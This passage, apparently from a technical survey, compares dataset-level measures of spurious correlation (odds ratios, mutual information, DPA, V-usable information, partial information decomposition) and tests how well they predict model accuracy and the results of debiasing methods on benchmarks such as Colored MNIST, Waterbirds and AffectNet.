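Wu and colleagues trained the language model BERT on a mixture of filtered original MNLI examples and filtered generated examples, and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs where word overlap is misleading. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 67.7%, though individual runs varied by several points. On the ordinary test set with the same kinds of text as the training data, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.4%. When they kept all the original examples and filtered only the additions, accuracy rose to 62.6% on HANS and 85.1% on the ordinary test set. Both training sets were nearly twice as large as the original, so the filter may not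 explain all of the improvement.

For an audit, it seems better to separate how strong a clue is from how much data supports it. One simple way is to rank values by the lower end of the confidence interval for P(y|s). For water, this lower bound is 0.67 with 50 photos and 0.38 with 5. However much data there is, a weak clue's lower bound won't stay above its true probability for long.

### Is the dataset a sample?

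Dominguez-Catena and colleagues leave out corrections for sample size because developers mostly train a model on one particular dataset, so its own properties matter more than those of the population it came from. They also argue that corrections can hide the bias of small datasets. But they say the corrections are necessary for generated datasets of variable size.

This is right for a model trained on the 1,000 photos, because the rule "water means boat" is correct on exactly 80% of the water photos and there is nothing to estimate. The model could still learn the link if it were an accident of sampling. *The Clever Hans Mirage* includes coincidences among spurious correlations, so correcting for chance would remove part of what the auditor wants to find.

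Sampling error matters when the conclusion goes beyond the dataset. For example, an auditor may want to know whether boats and water are correlated in internet photos generally, whether the next batch of photos will have the same bias, or whether one way of collecting photos is worse than another. Sampling error also matters when an auditor checks only part of a large dataset.

Comparisons between datasets of different sizes need particular care. The 20 facial-expression datasets range from 210 images to about 290,000. If age and emotion were unrelated in the population, random samples of these two sizes, with nine age groups and seven emotions, would typically give a Cramér's V of about 0.20 and 0.005 respectively. The first figure is just below 0.204, the threshold for a strong association in a table of this shape. Such chance associations are less likely in the real laboratory datasets,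 because laboratories usually photograph each subject showing every emotion. Still, an uncorrected V describes the data a model would train on and is poor evidence about how the images were collected.

### Wrong attribute labels

So far the table has had the right background for every photo. Suppose instead that an annotator mislabels some backgrounds at random, without regard to whether there is a boat:

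| Backgrounds mislabelled | None | 2% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(boat given water) | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| P(water given boat) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Odds ratio | 59.3 | 21.4 | 5.9 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.110 | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Magnitude of water (nats) | 1.15 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Prevalence at 0.1 nats | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

An error rate of 10% reduces P(boat|water) from 0.80 to 0.30 because water is so rare that 95 of the 140 photos now labelled "water" show land. P(water|boat) rises slightly, because the annotator labels 6 of the 60 boats on land as "water" but only 4 of the 40 boats on water as "land". Prevalence more than doubles, because more photos carry the label "water" and its magnitude is still just above the threshold. With slightly more errors, prevalence would drop to zero.

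The original table had 35 more boats on water than independence would give. When the background label has two possible values and an error rate of e, random errors multiply this surplus by 1 − 2e, so at 10% it falls to 28. An auditor who knows e from rechecking some of the labels can recover the original surplus by dividing by 1 − 2e, which here gives 28 / 0.8 = 35. This doesn't work at an error rate of 50%, because the labels then contain no information about the background.

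Labelling errors can raise mutual information only if they depend on the target. The COCO captions could contain such errors if the people writing them assumed that a distant skateboarder was a man. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues take their demographic labels from FairFace, a model that predicts apparent age, race and gender from a face. They report that its accuracy is good for gender and race but more modest for age, so random errors would weaken the age associations most. But if the model tended to overestimate the age of frowning people, it would create a link between age and anger that isn't in the photos.

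### Measures that train a predictor

Some attributes don't fit in a table. The background might be a continuous quantity, such as the share of the picture that is water, or the spurious attribute might be the whole second sentence of a pair. Continuous attributes can be sorted into bins, but wide bins hide differences and narrow ones add noise. With 100 bins and 1,000 photos, the expected error in mutual information is 0.07 bits, while the real link between water and boats is 0.110 bits.

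Another approach is to train a model to predict the label from the attribute and measure how well it does. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, use this approach to study bias amplification. They call the predictor an attacker and score it with a quality function Q, such as accuracy. In the direction from attribute to target,

dataset bias = Q(attacker's predictions from S, true labels).

They then train a second attacker to predict the labels that the model under study has assigned, which gives the model bias. Directional predictability amplification, or DPA, is the difference between the two divided by their sum:

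DPA = (model bias − dataset bias) / (model bias + dataset bias).

Only the dataset bias measures the data, and it ignores base rates when Q is accuracy. For the photos, the best attacker scores 0.93 from the background, but it would score 0.90 from an unrelated attribute by always predicting "no boat". Tokas and colleagues describe a similar case in which 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs and a quarter of each group is hired. By their measure, this dataset is biased, and they recommend the earlier measure by Wang and Russakovsky for such cases. DPA also gives only a total for each direction, so opposite changes for different classes can cancel out.

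Before calculating DPA, Tokas and colleagues flip true labels at random until they are as inaccurate as the model's predictions. In one COMPAS experiment, a model predicted race with about 69% accuracy, so they flipped 31% of the race labels. This weakened the association between race and reoffending in the true labels, leaving only 38% of the original surplus. The raw counts had suggested that the model reduced the association, but DPA was positive, at 0.063. The sign of the result therefore depends on whether random flips are a fair substitute for the model's mistakes, which usually depend on the person's other data.

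Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, use a measure that does allow for base rates. The V here is a family of models, such as all versions of BERT that training could produce, and has nothing to do with Cramér's V. For an attribute S,

V-usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|S).

H_V(Y|S) is the lowest average loss any model in the family can achieve when it receives S, and H_V(Y) is the lowest when it receives a blank input. If the family includes every possible function, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|S) is ordinary mutual information. Encrypting a text leaves its mutual information with the label unchanged, but makes most of that information unusable to BERT.

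One estimates the measure by training one model with the attribute as input and another with blank inputs, then comparing their losses on held-out data. Using held-out data also deals with the file names that Nam and colleagues had to exclude. A model can memorise the label for each file name in the training set, but new photos have new names, so file names provide zero usable information.

The method works for attributes that would be hopeless in a table. Ethayarajh and colleagues gave BERT only the second sentence of each SNLI pair and found about 0.57 bits of usable information, nearly half of the 1.19 bits in the full pair. In a hate-speech dataset, the full text had 0.724 bits and a list of just 50 potentially offensive words had 0.490. (Some of those words are legitimate evidence of hate speech, so a high score again doesn't show that a correlation is spurious.)

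All these figures depend on the predictor, and one that is too simple can miss a strong association. In the earlier example with two corner pixels, the pair carries 0.278 bits about the group, but a linear model that adds up a contribution from each pixel would detect none of this information, because neither pixel is informative by itself. Of four language models given the same SNLI sentences, BART extracted the most information and the small version of GPT-2 the least.

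The estimates also depend on how long the model is trained. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained each model for ten passes through the data. By the end, the estimates of usable information were at their lowest, although accuracy was only slightly below its peak. The models had begun to overfit and gave the correct labels lower probabilities, which raises the loss long before it changes the predicted labels. Overfitting is worse on small datasets. When data are scarce, estimates of ordinary mutual information tend to be too high, whereas estimates of usable information from new data tend to be too low, because the trained model is worse than the best one in its family.

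Tokas and colleagues argue that DPA is less sensitive to the choice of attacker because it is a ratio. On imSitu, it stayed fairly steady as they varied the attacker's width from 5 to 40 units, while the plain difference between model bias and dataset bias fluctuated. But if a weaker attacker halves both bias scores, DPA stays the same even though the measured dataset bias has halved. Auditors comparing the bias of their datasets therefore need to use the same kind of predictor and train it in the same way. They should use a flexible predictor, tested on new data, to estimate how much information an attribute contains, or a particular kind of model if they want to know how much that kind could use.

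## Do the measures predict what a trained model will do?

An auditor who finds a strong spurious correlation in a dataset wants to know how much it will harm a model. In 2020, Nam and colleagues published some early evidence from networks trained on versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 with increasing shares of bias-aligned images. They tested the networks on images in which every class appeared equally often with every attribute value, so a network that used only colour would get 10% right.

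| Training images aligned | U of target given attribute | Magnitude of each value (nats) | Accuracy on Colored MNIST | Accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 2.38 | 77.6% | 45.2% |
| 98% | 0.94 | 3.20 | 62.3% | 30.2% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 3.82 | 50.3% | 22.7% |
| 99.5% | 0.98 | 4.44 | 35.3% | 17.9% |

Networks trained on unbiased data reached 96.4% and 80.0%, so the strength of the correlation affects accuracy. But P(y|s) and U hardly change over this range, while accuracy on Colored MNIST falls by more than half. It falls 15 points when alignment rises from 95% to 98%, and another 15 when alignment rises from 99% to 99.5%, a step one sixth the size.

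The KL magnitude with the base rates first follows the decline in accuracy more closely. On Colored MNIST, accuracy fell by about 19 points per extra nat in the first two steps and 24 in the last. This makes sense if networks learn to ignore the colour from counterexamples, because this magnitude grows logarithmically as counterexamples become rarer. The fit is worse on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where accuracy was already approaching the 10% floor.

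The size of the dataset stayed the same, so the share of counterexamples and their number changed together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. On Colored MNIST, the number fell from about 3,000 to 300. The number probably matters too, as the experiment by Lee and colleagues suggested, but none of the measures accounts for it.

### Swapping the digit and the colour

A researcher can train a network on Colored MNIST to recognise colours instead of digits, which makes the digit the spurious attribute. Nam and colleagues tried both versions at 99% alignment. Swapping the two variables only exchanges the rows and columns of the joint table. Since the ten digits and ten colours are about equally common, every measure stays the same, with P(y|s) at 0.99 and the conditional entropy at 0.11 bits.

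| Target | Spurious attribute | Accuracy after biased training | Accuracy after unbiased training | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% | 47.8% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% | 0.03% |
| Object | Corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% | 71.6% |
| Corruption | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% | 1.3% |

The networks that predicted digits lost nearly half their accuracy, while those that predicted colours lost almost none. No measure calculated from the joint table can explain this difference. Even Nam and colleagues' definition of a biased dataset, which requires low conditional entropy and an attribute that a model can learn, covers all four cases.

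Their explanation is that a network relies on whichever attribute is easier to learn. They call a bias malignant if it lowers accuracy on unbiased data and benign if it doesn't. The training curves fit this explanation. Under malignant bias, the loss on aligned samples soon fell to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting samples rose at first and then fell. Under benign bias, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

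Labelling a bias malignant, though, requires training one model on biased data and another on unbiased data, so the label can't predict the result of that training. The reasoning also risks being circular if the only evidence that colour is easier than digit is that networks prefer it. There is some independent evidence, because networks trained on unbiased data were slightly more accurate on colours than on digits, and much more accurate on corruptions than on objects. In both datasets, bias hurt performance only on the target with the lower accuracy, but two datasets are too few to establish a rule.

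### One biased colour or ten

If the task stays the same, changes in the table should matter more. Kuang and colleagues varied the magnitude of the bias and its prevalence (the share of the data with a biased value) in a version of Colored MNIST with coloured backgrounds. The next table gives their results for ordinary training. The average magnitude is the lautum information, which needs no threshold.

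| Training data | U of target given attribute | Average magnitude (nats) | Accuracy on conflicting images | Accuracy on all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0 | 0 | n/a | 94.1% |
| Ten colours, P(y given s) = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 91.1% | 91.7% |
| One colour, P(y given s) = 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 85.2% | 89.8% |
| Ten colours, P(y given s) = 0.98 | 0.94 | 3.20 | 48.5% | 53.4% |

In the last two rows, a biased colour has the same P(y|s) and magnitude, but accuracy on conflicting images differs by 37 points. The setting with one biased colour even has fewer conflicting images to learn from, 0.2% of the training data compared with 2%.

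The likely reason is that nine tenths of its images have a colour that doesn't identify the digit, so the network has to learn shapes to classify them. It can then use shapes to classify images with the biased colour too. A score for a single value can't predict this, because the harm from a red background depends on what the network learns from images with other backgrounds. This is a good reason to report prevalence alongside magnitude.

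In the one-colour setting, however, the bias can also lower accuracy on "neutral" images. Suppose again that red goes with the digit 6. The conflicting images, which are red but show another digit, make up 9% of a balanced test set. Overall accuracy is 4.3 points lower than with unbiased training, and the lower accuracy on conflicting images accounts for only 0.8 of those points. Most of the remaining loss probably comes from 6s on other backgrounds, which Kuang and colleagues classify as neutral even though the network saw very few of them in training.

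U and the average magnitude rank the two middle rows differently. U is higher for ten weakly biased colours, while the average magnitude is higher for one strongly biased colour. The results on Colored MNIST support the average magnitude's ranking, but those on Corrupted CIFAR-10 are mixed. There, accuracy on conflicting images was lower with one strongly biased value (55.9% against 62.5%), but accuracy on all test images was slightly higher (65.1% against 64.3%).

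None of the measures predicts a model's exact accuracy. With ten values at 0.98, networks in this study reached 53.4% on Colored MNIST, while those that Nam and colleagues trained at 98% alignment reached 62.3%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, this study's networks scored higher, at 35.4% against 30.2%. The joint tables are the same in both studies, so the gaps must come from the images or the training.

### When debiasing makes a model worse

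Researchers have used diagonal benchmarks to develop methods that reduce a model's reliance on a spurious attribute. One of the first was LfF, short for "Learning from Failure", which Nam and colleagues proposed for datasets without attribute labels. It trains two networks at the same time. The first uses a loss function that gives more weight to samples it already classifies well, which pushes it towards whatever is easy to learn. The second gives each sample the weight

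W = loss of first network / (loss of first network + loss of second network).

Suppose the first network has a loss of 0.1 on an aligned image and 4 on a conflicting one, and the second has a loss of 1 on both. The images' weights are then 0.09 and 0.80, so the second network learns mainly from the conflicting image. When 99.5% of the training images were aligned, LfF raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 35.3% to 63.4%.

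Kuang and colleagues then tried it on data with less bias. The figures below are for conflicting images, except in the first row, where they are for all test images:

| Training data | Ordinary training | LfF | LfF with DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |
| Ten colours, P(y given s) = 0.5 | 91.1% | 68.4% | 91.0% |
| One colour, P(y given s) = 0.98 | 85.2% | 58.0% | 90.6% |
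| Ten colours, P(y given s) = 0.98 | 48.5% | 65.6% | 66.9% |

LfF helped only on the diagonal benchmark. On unbiased data, it was 24 points less accurate than ordinary training, and three related methods also did worse, with accuracies of 75% to 84%. This happens because the first network also learns the digits when colour gives little help. Its loss is then low on most of the neutral images, so LfF gives them little weight, although they are the best ones for learning shapes.

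DiD, or "Debias in Destruction", is the remedy that Kuang and colleagues propose. It cuts each image into patches and shuffles them before the first network receives it. The shuffling destroys the shape of the digit but leaves the colour, so the first network can learn little except the bias. (For text, they shuffle the words.)

The results on found data also varied. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to samples that a first model got wrong. It raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 73.1% on CelebA and from 50.9% to 59.5% on CivilComments-WILDS, a collection of online comments, but lowered it from 76.4% to 73.0% on MNLI. Adding DiD recovered most of that loss but didn't beat ordinary training.

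Knowing the prevalence would therefore help someone decide whether to use such a method. But these methods are for people without attribute labels, who can't count the joint table. People with labels can use Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced together with Waterbirds and which trains directly for the worst group. It had the highest worst-group accuracy on all three of these datasets (91.5%, 80.2% and 78.7%).

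### How easily a model can use the attribute

The swap experiment shows that the joint table leaves out how easy each attribute is to learn. Hermann and colleagues varied this ease of learning, or availability, separately from predictivity. Each example in their artificial data starts from two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature that a good classifier should use.

They then embed both numbers in an input with 100 dimensions. They can make a feature more available by scaling it up, or harder to recover by passing it through several layers of a random network before embedding it. Neither change affects the joint table.

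To measure how much a trained network uses the shortcut, they give it 900 test points spread evenly over the possible values of z_s and z_c. They calculate how closely its answers follow the sign of z_s, subtract how closely they follow the sign of z_c, and call the result its reliance. Some reliance can be justified, since both features carry information, so they compare the network with the statistically best classifier:

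shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier.

The scale runs from −1 to 1, and one network in their examples scored 0.53.

The size of the availability bias depended on the kind of network. Linear networks had almost none, networks with a single nonlinear hidden layer had some, and deeper networks had more. Hermann and colleagues support this with a mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks, which relies on several approximations. In that analysis, the bias is absent from linear networks but present in those that use ReLU, a common nonlinear activation function. So even with a dataset measure that included availability, one would need to know the kind of model to predict what it does.

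Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, combine the two quantities in a formula. For two classes, let α be the share of aligned samples, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and core features. In their theoretical model, a network learns the spurious feature faster at the start of training if

β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c.

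If both classes and both values are equally common, 2α − 1 is Cramér's V, so the formula multiplies a familiar measure of association in the table by the strength of the attribute. At 95% alignment, the spurious feature has to be 1.11 times as strong as the core feature to outweigh it. The required ratio rises to two at 75% alignment and five at 60%.

While the condition holds, the early loss is below log 2 (the loss of a coin-flip guess) on aligned samples and above it on conflicting samples. This agrees with the training curves for malignant bias. The formula also suggests why a weak correlation can do harm if the attribute is very easy to learn, and why a near-perfect correlation can be harmless if the attribute is hard to learn.

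The condition doesn't explain the whole alignment sweep. Between 95% and 99.5% alignment, 2α − 1 rises only from 0.90 to 0.99, yet accuracy on Colored MNIST fell by 42 points. Colored MNIST has ten classes, so the comparison is loose. The condition is about which feature a network learns first. How well the network later recovers probably depends more on how many counterexamples it sees.

Applying the formula to photos is difficult because nobody knows β_s and β_c in advance. Fazla and Hashemi treat them as unknowns in the theory. In practice, they train one network to learn the easy feature and a second to learn what the first missed, then use the two networks' losses to score the difficulty of each part of an image. On Waterbirds, ordinary training on 10% of the images, selected using these scores, improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. The selection also changes the balance between groups,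 so the gain doesn't show how much the birds' difficulty matters by itself.

Benchmarks have begun to vary some of these properties. SpuCo, a software package for testing methods against spurious correlations, includes a version of MNIST in which users can adjust the difficulty of the spurious feature, the label noise and the feature noise.

### How much the object itself reveals

A boat that fills the frame is easy to recognise without the water, but if fog hides the boat, the water may be the only clue. The joint table of labels and backgrounds could be the same in both cases because it doesn't record what the object looks like.

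Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, add the object to the calculation. They take the mutual information between the label Y and the pair of background S and object F, and split it into four parts, none of which can be negative:

I(Y; S, F) = unique(S) + unique(F) + redundant + synergistic.

Unique information is available from only one of the two, and redundant information is available from either. Synergistic information requires both, as with the two corner pixels that identified a group only together. The background's ordinary mutual information with the label is the sum of its unique information and the redundant information.

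Halder and colleagues propose unique(S) as the measure of spuriousness. They define it as

unique(S) = min over Q of I_Q(Y; S | F),

where I_Q(Y; S | F) is the information that the background adds once the object is known. Q runs over all joint distributions that keep the true table of labels and backgrounds and the true table of labels and objects. Taking the minimum removes whatever arises only from combining S and F.

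For the 1,000 photos, the background has 0.110 bits of mutual information with the label. If fog hid every object completely, all 0.110 bits would be unique to the background. If every object were perfectly recognisable, all 0.110 bits would be redundant, and another 0.359 bits, equal to the conditional entropy H(Y|S), would be unique to the object.

Here unique(S) is zero because someone who saw only the object could invent a background as informative about the label as the real one, by writing "water" for 40% of boats and 1.1% of other scenes. Halder and colleagues show that unique(S) is zero exactly when such an imitation is possible, a condition known as Blackwell sufficiency.

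To apply the measure to images, the method first separates each object from its background. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, then sorts the objects and backgrounds into clusters. The four parts are calculated from a joint table of the clusters and labels.

They tested the measure on Waterbirds and on two versions of Dominoes, a dataset that puts a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or truck. The vehicle is the target and the digit is the spurious attribute. For each dataset, they compared the original with a version in which all four groups were the same size:

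| Dataset | unique(S), original | Worst-group accuracy, original | unique(S), balanced | Worst-group accuracy, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.167 | 29.8% | 0.0001 | 86.6% |
| Dominoes 1.0 | 0.173 | 90.7% | 0.0002 | 91.4% |
| Dominoes 2.0 | 0.562 | 79.8% | 0.246 | 86.9% |

Versions with mixed backgrounds, such as half land and half water, scored below 0.0001 and had worst-group accuracies between 86% and 96%. Within each dataset, lower scores mostly went with higher accuracy. This relationship did not hold between datasets. Waterbirds and Dominoes 1.0 have nearly the same original score but differ by 61 percentage points in worst-group accuracy.

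Some of the scores look wrong. The label in Waterbirds depends only on the bird's species, so a perfect observer could determine it from the bird alone, and the background's true unique information about the label should be close to zero. The estimate is high because the clusters capture almost nothing about the birds. The bird's unique and redundant information add up to less than 0.01, although the label's entropy is 0.782 bits.

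The score therefore depends on which features the autoencoder makes easy to extract, so it is closer to a measure of availability than of information in the strict sense. It could still be useful, as V-usable information is, but only if the model an auditor plans to train can easily extract the same features.

The balanced version of Dominoes 2.0 has a unique(S) score of 0.246. If each vehicle appears equally often with each digit, the mutual information between the digit label and the vehicle is zero, and unique(S) can't exceed the mutual information. The score must then come from estimation error or from some other difference between the digit images.

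Halder and colleagues acknowledge two limitations: someone has to know which features are spurious and which are core, and small changes to a dataset can greatly change the scores.

In *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2025) develop the approach further. They use simple examples and counterexamples to examine what several candidate measures capture and miss, then propose a new measure based on the decomposition. They report that it agrees with worst-group accuracy and other measures of generalisation on six benchmark datasets. The decomposition can also show whether the best classifier needs the spurious feature, the core feature, either one, or both together, which no measure of labels and backgrounds alone can show.

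### Comparing one dataset with another

An auditor choosing between two datasets needs a measure that works across datasets, but it is hard to test whether a measure does so using worst-group accuracy. With ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, Kuang and colleagues 56.5%, and Halder and colleagues 29.8%. If all three used the standard training set, no measure of that set could have predicted all three results.

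Worst-group accuracy on CelebA's hair-colour task is in the same range. *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (Seo, Lee and Han, 2022) reports 53.2% with ordinary training. But U is 0.138 for this task, a fifth of its value for Waterbirds, so someone who relied on U would have expected much higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA than on Waterbirds.

Rare classes may explain part of the discrepancy. Only about 15% of the people in the training set are blond, which makes blond hair harder to predict regardless of a person's gender. Seo and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a trained network, using data resampled to reduce the class imbalance. Worst-group accuracy rose by 19 points, although the features the network extracted from the photos had not changed.

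U, lift and the excess are designed to remove the effect of base rates, but worst-group accuracy depends on them. A measure can therefore describe the correlation correctly and still fail to predict worst-group accuracy.

Seo and colleagues prefer to measure how much information a network's features contain about gender once the hair colour is known. This was 0.435 after ordinary training and only slightly lower, 0.409, after Group DRO, even though Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 77.6%. Whether Group DRO removed the bias therefore depends on whether bias is judged by the features or by the predictions. A dataset measure that predicts bias well in one may predict it badly in the other.

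Dominguez-Catena and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Biased Heritage*. They made 66 versions of the AffectNet face dataset with different kinds and amounts of gender or racial bias, keeping the number of images and the mix of emotions constant for each attribute. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, three times on each version, and compared the bias in the data with seven measures of bias in the 198 models.

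Cramér's V had a moderate rank correlation with all seven, from 0.53 to 0.70. The correlation was highest for demographic parity, which compares how often a model predicts each emotion for each group. So V helps predict what a model will do, at least among variants of one dataset and with one kind of model.

It got an important comparison wrong, however. In some versions only the happy faces were biased, while in others the angry and sad faces were biased in opposite directions. V was higher for the first kind, but most of the model measures showed more bias for the second. (At the most extreme settings, a few of the model measures agreed with V.)

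Judging by the published counts, one reason may be that V gives more weight to common emotions, while most of the model measures average over the seven emotions equally. Happy faces make up 46% of the images, and angry and sad faces together only 15%. If women are 80% of the happy faces and half of all the others, V is 0.31. This bias raises the share of women in the whole dataset to 64%, so every other emotion seems to have too few women. If women are instead 80% of the angry faces, 20% of the sad ones and half of the rest, V is only 0.23.

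Another third of the versions had unequal numbers of women and men, or of racial groups, but the same mix in every emotion. Emotion and group were independent, so V was zero. Among these versions, the gaps in how well the models recognised each group's emotions still tended to be larger when the groups were more unequal in size, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The effect was weaker than that of linking groups to emotions, but a model can work better for some groups than for others even when its dataset has no correlation between attribute and label.
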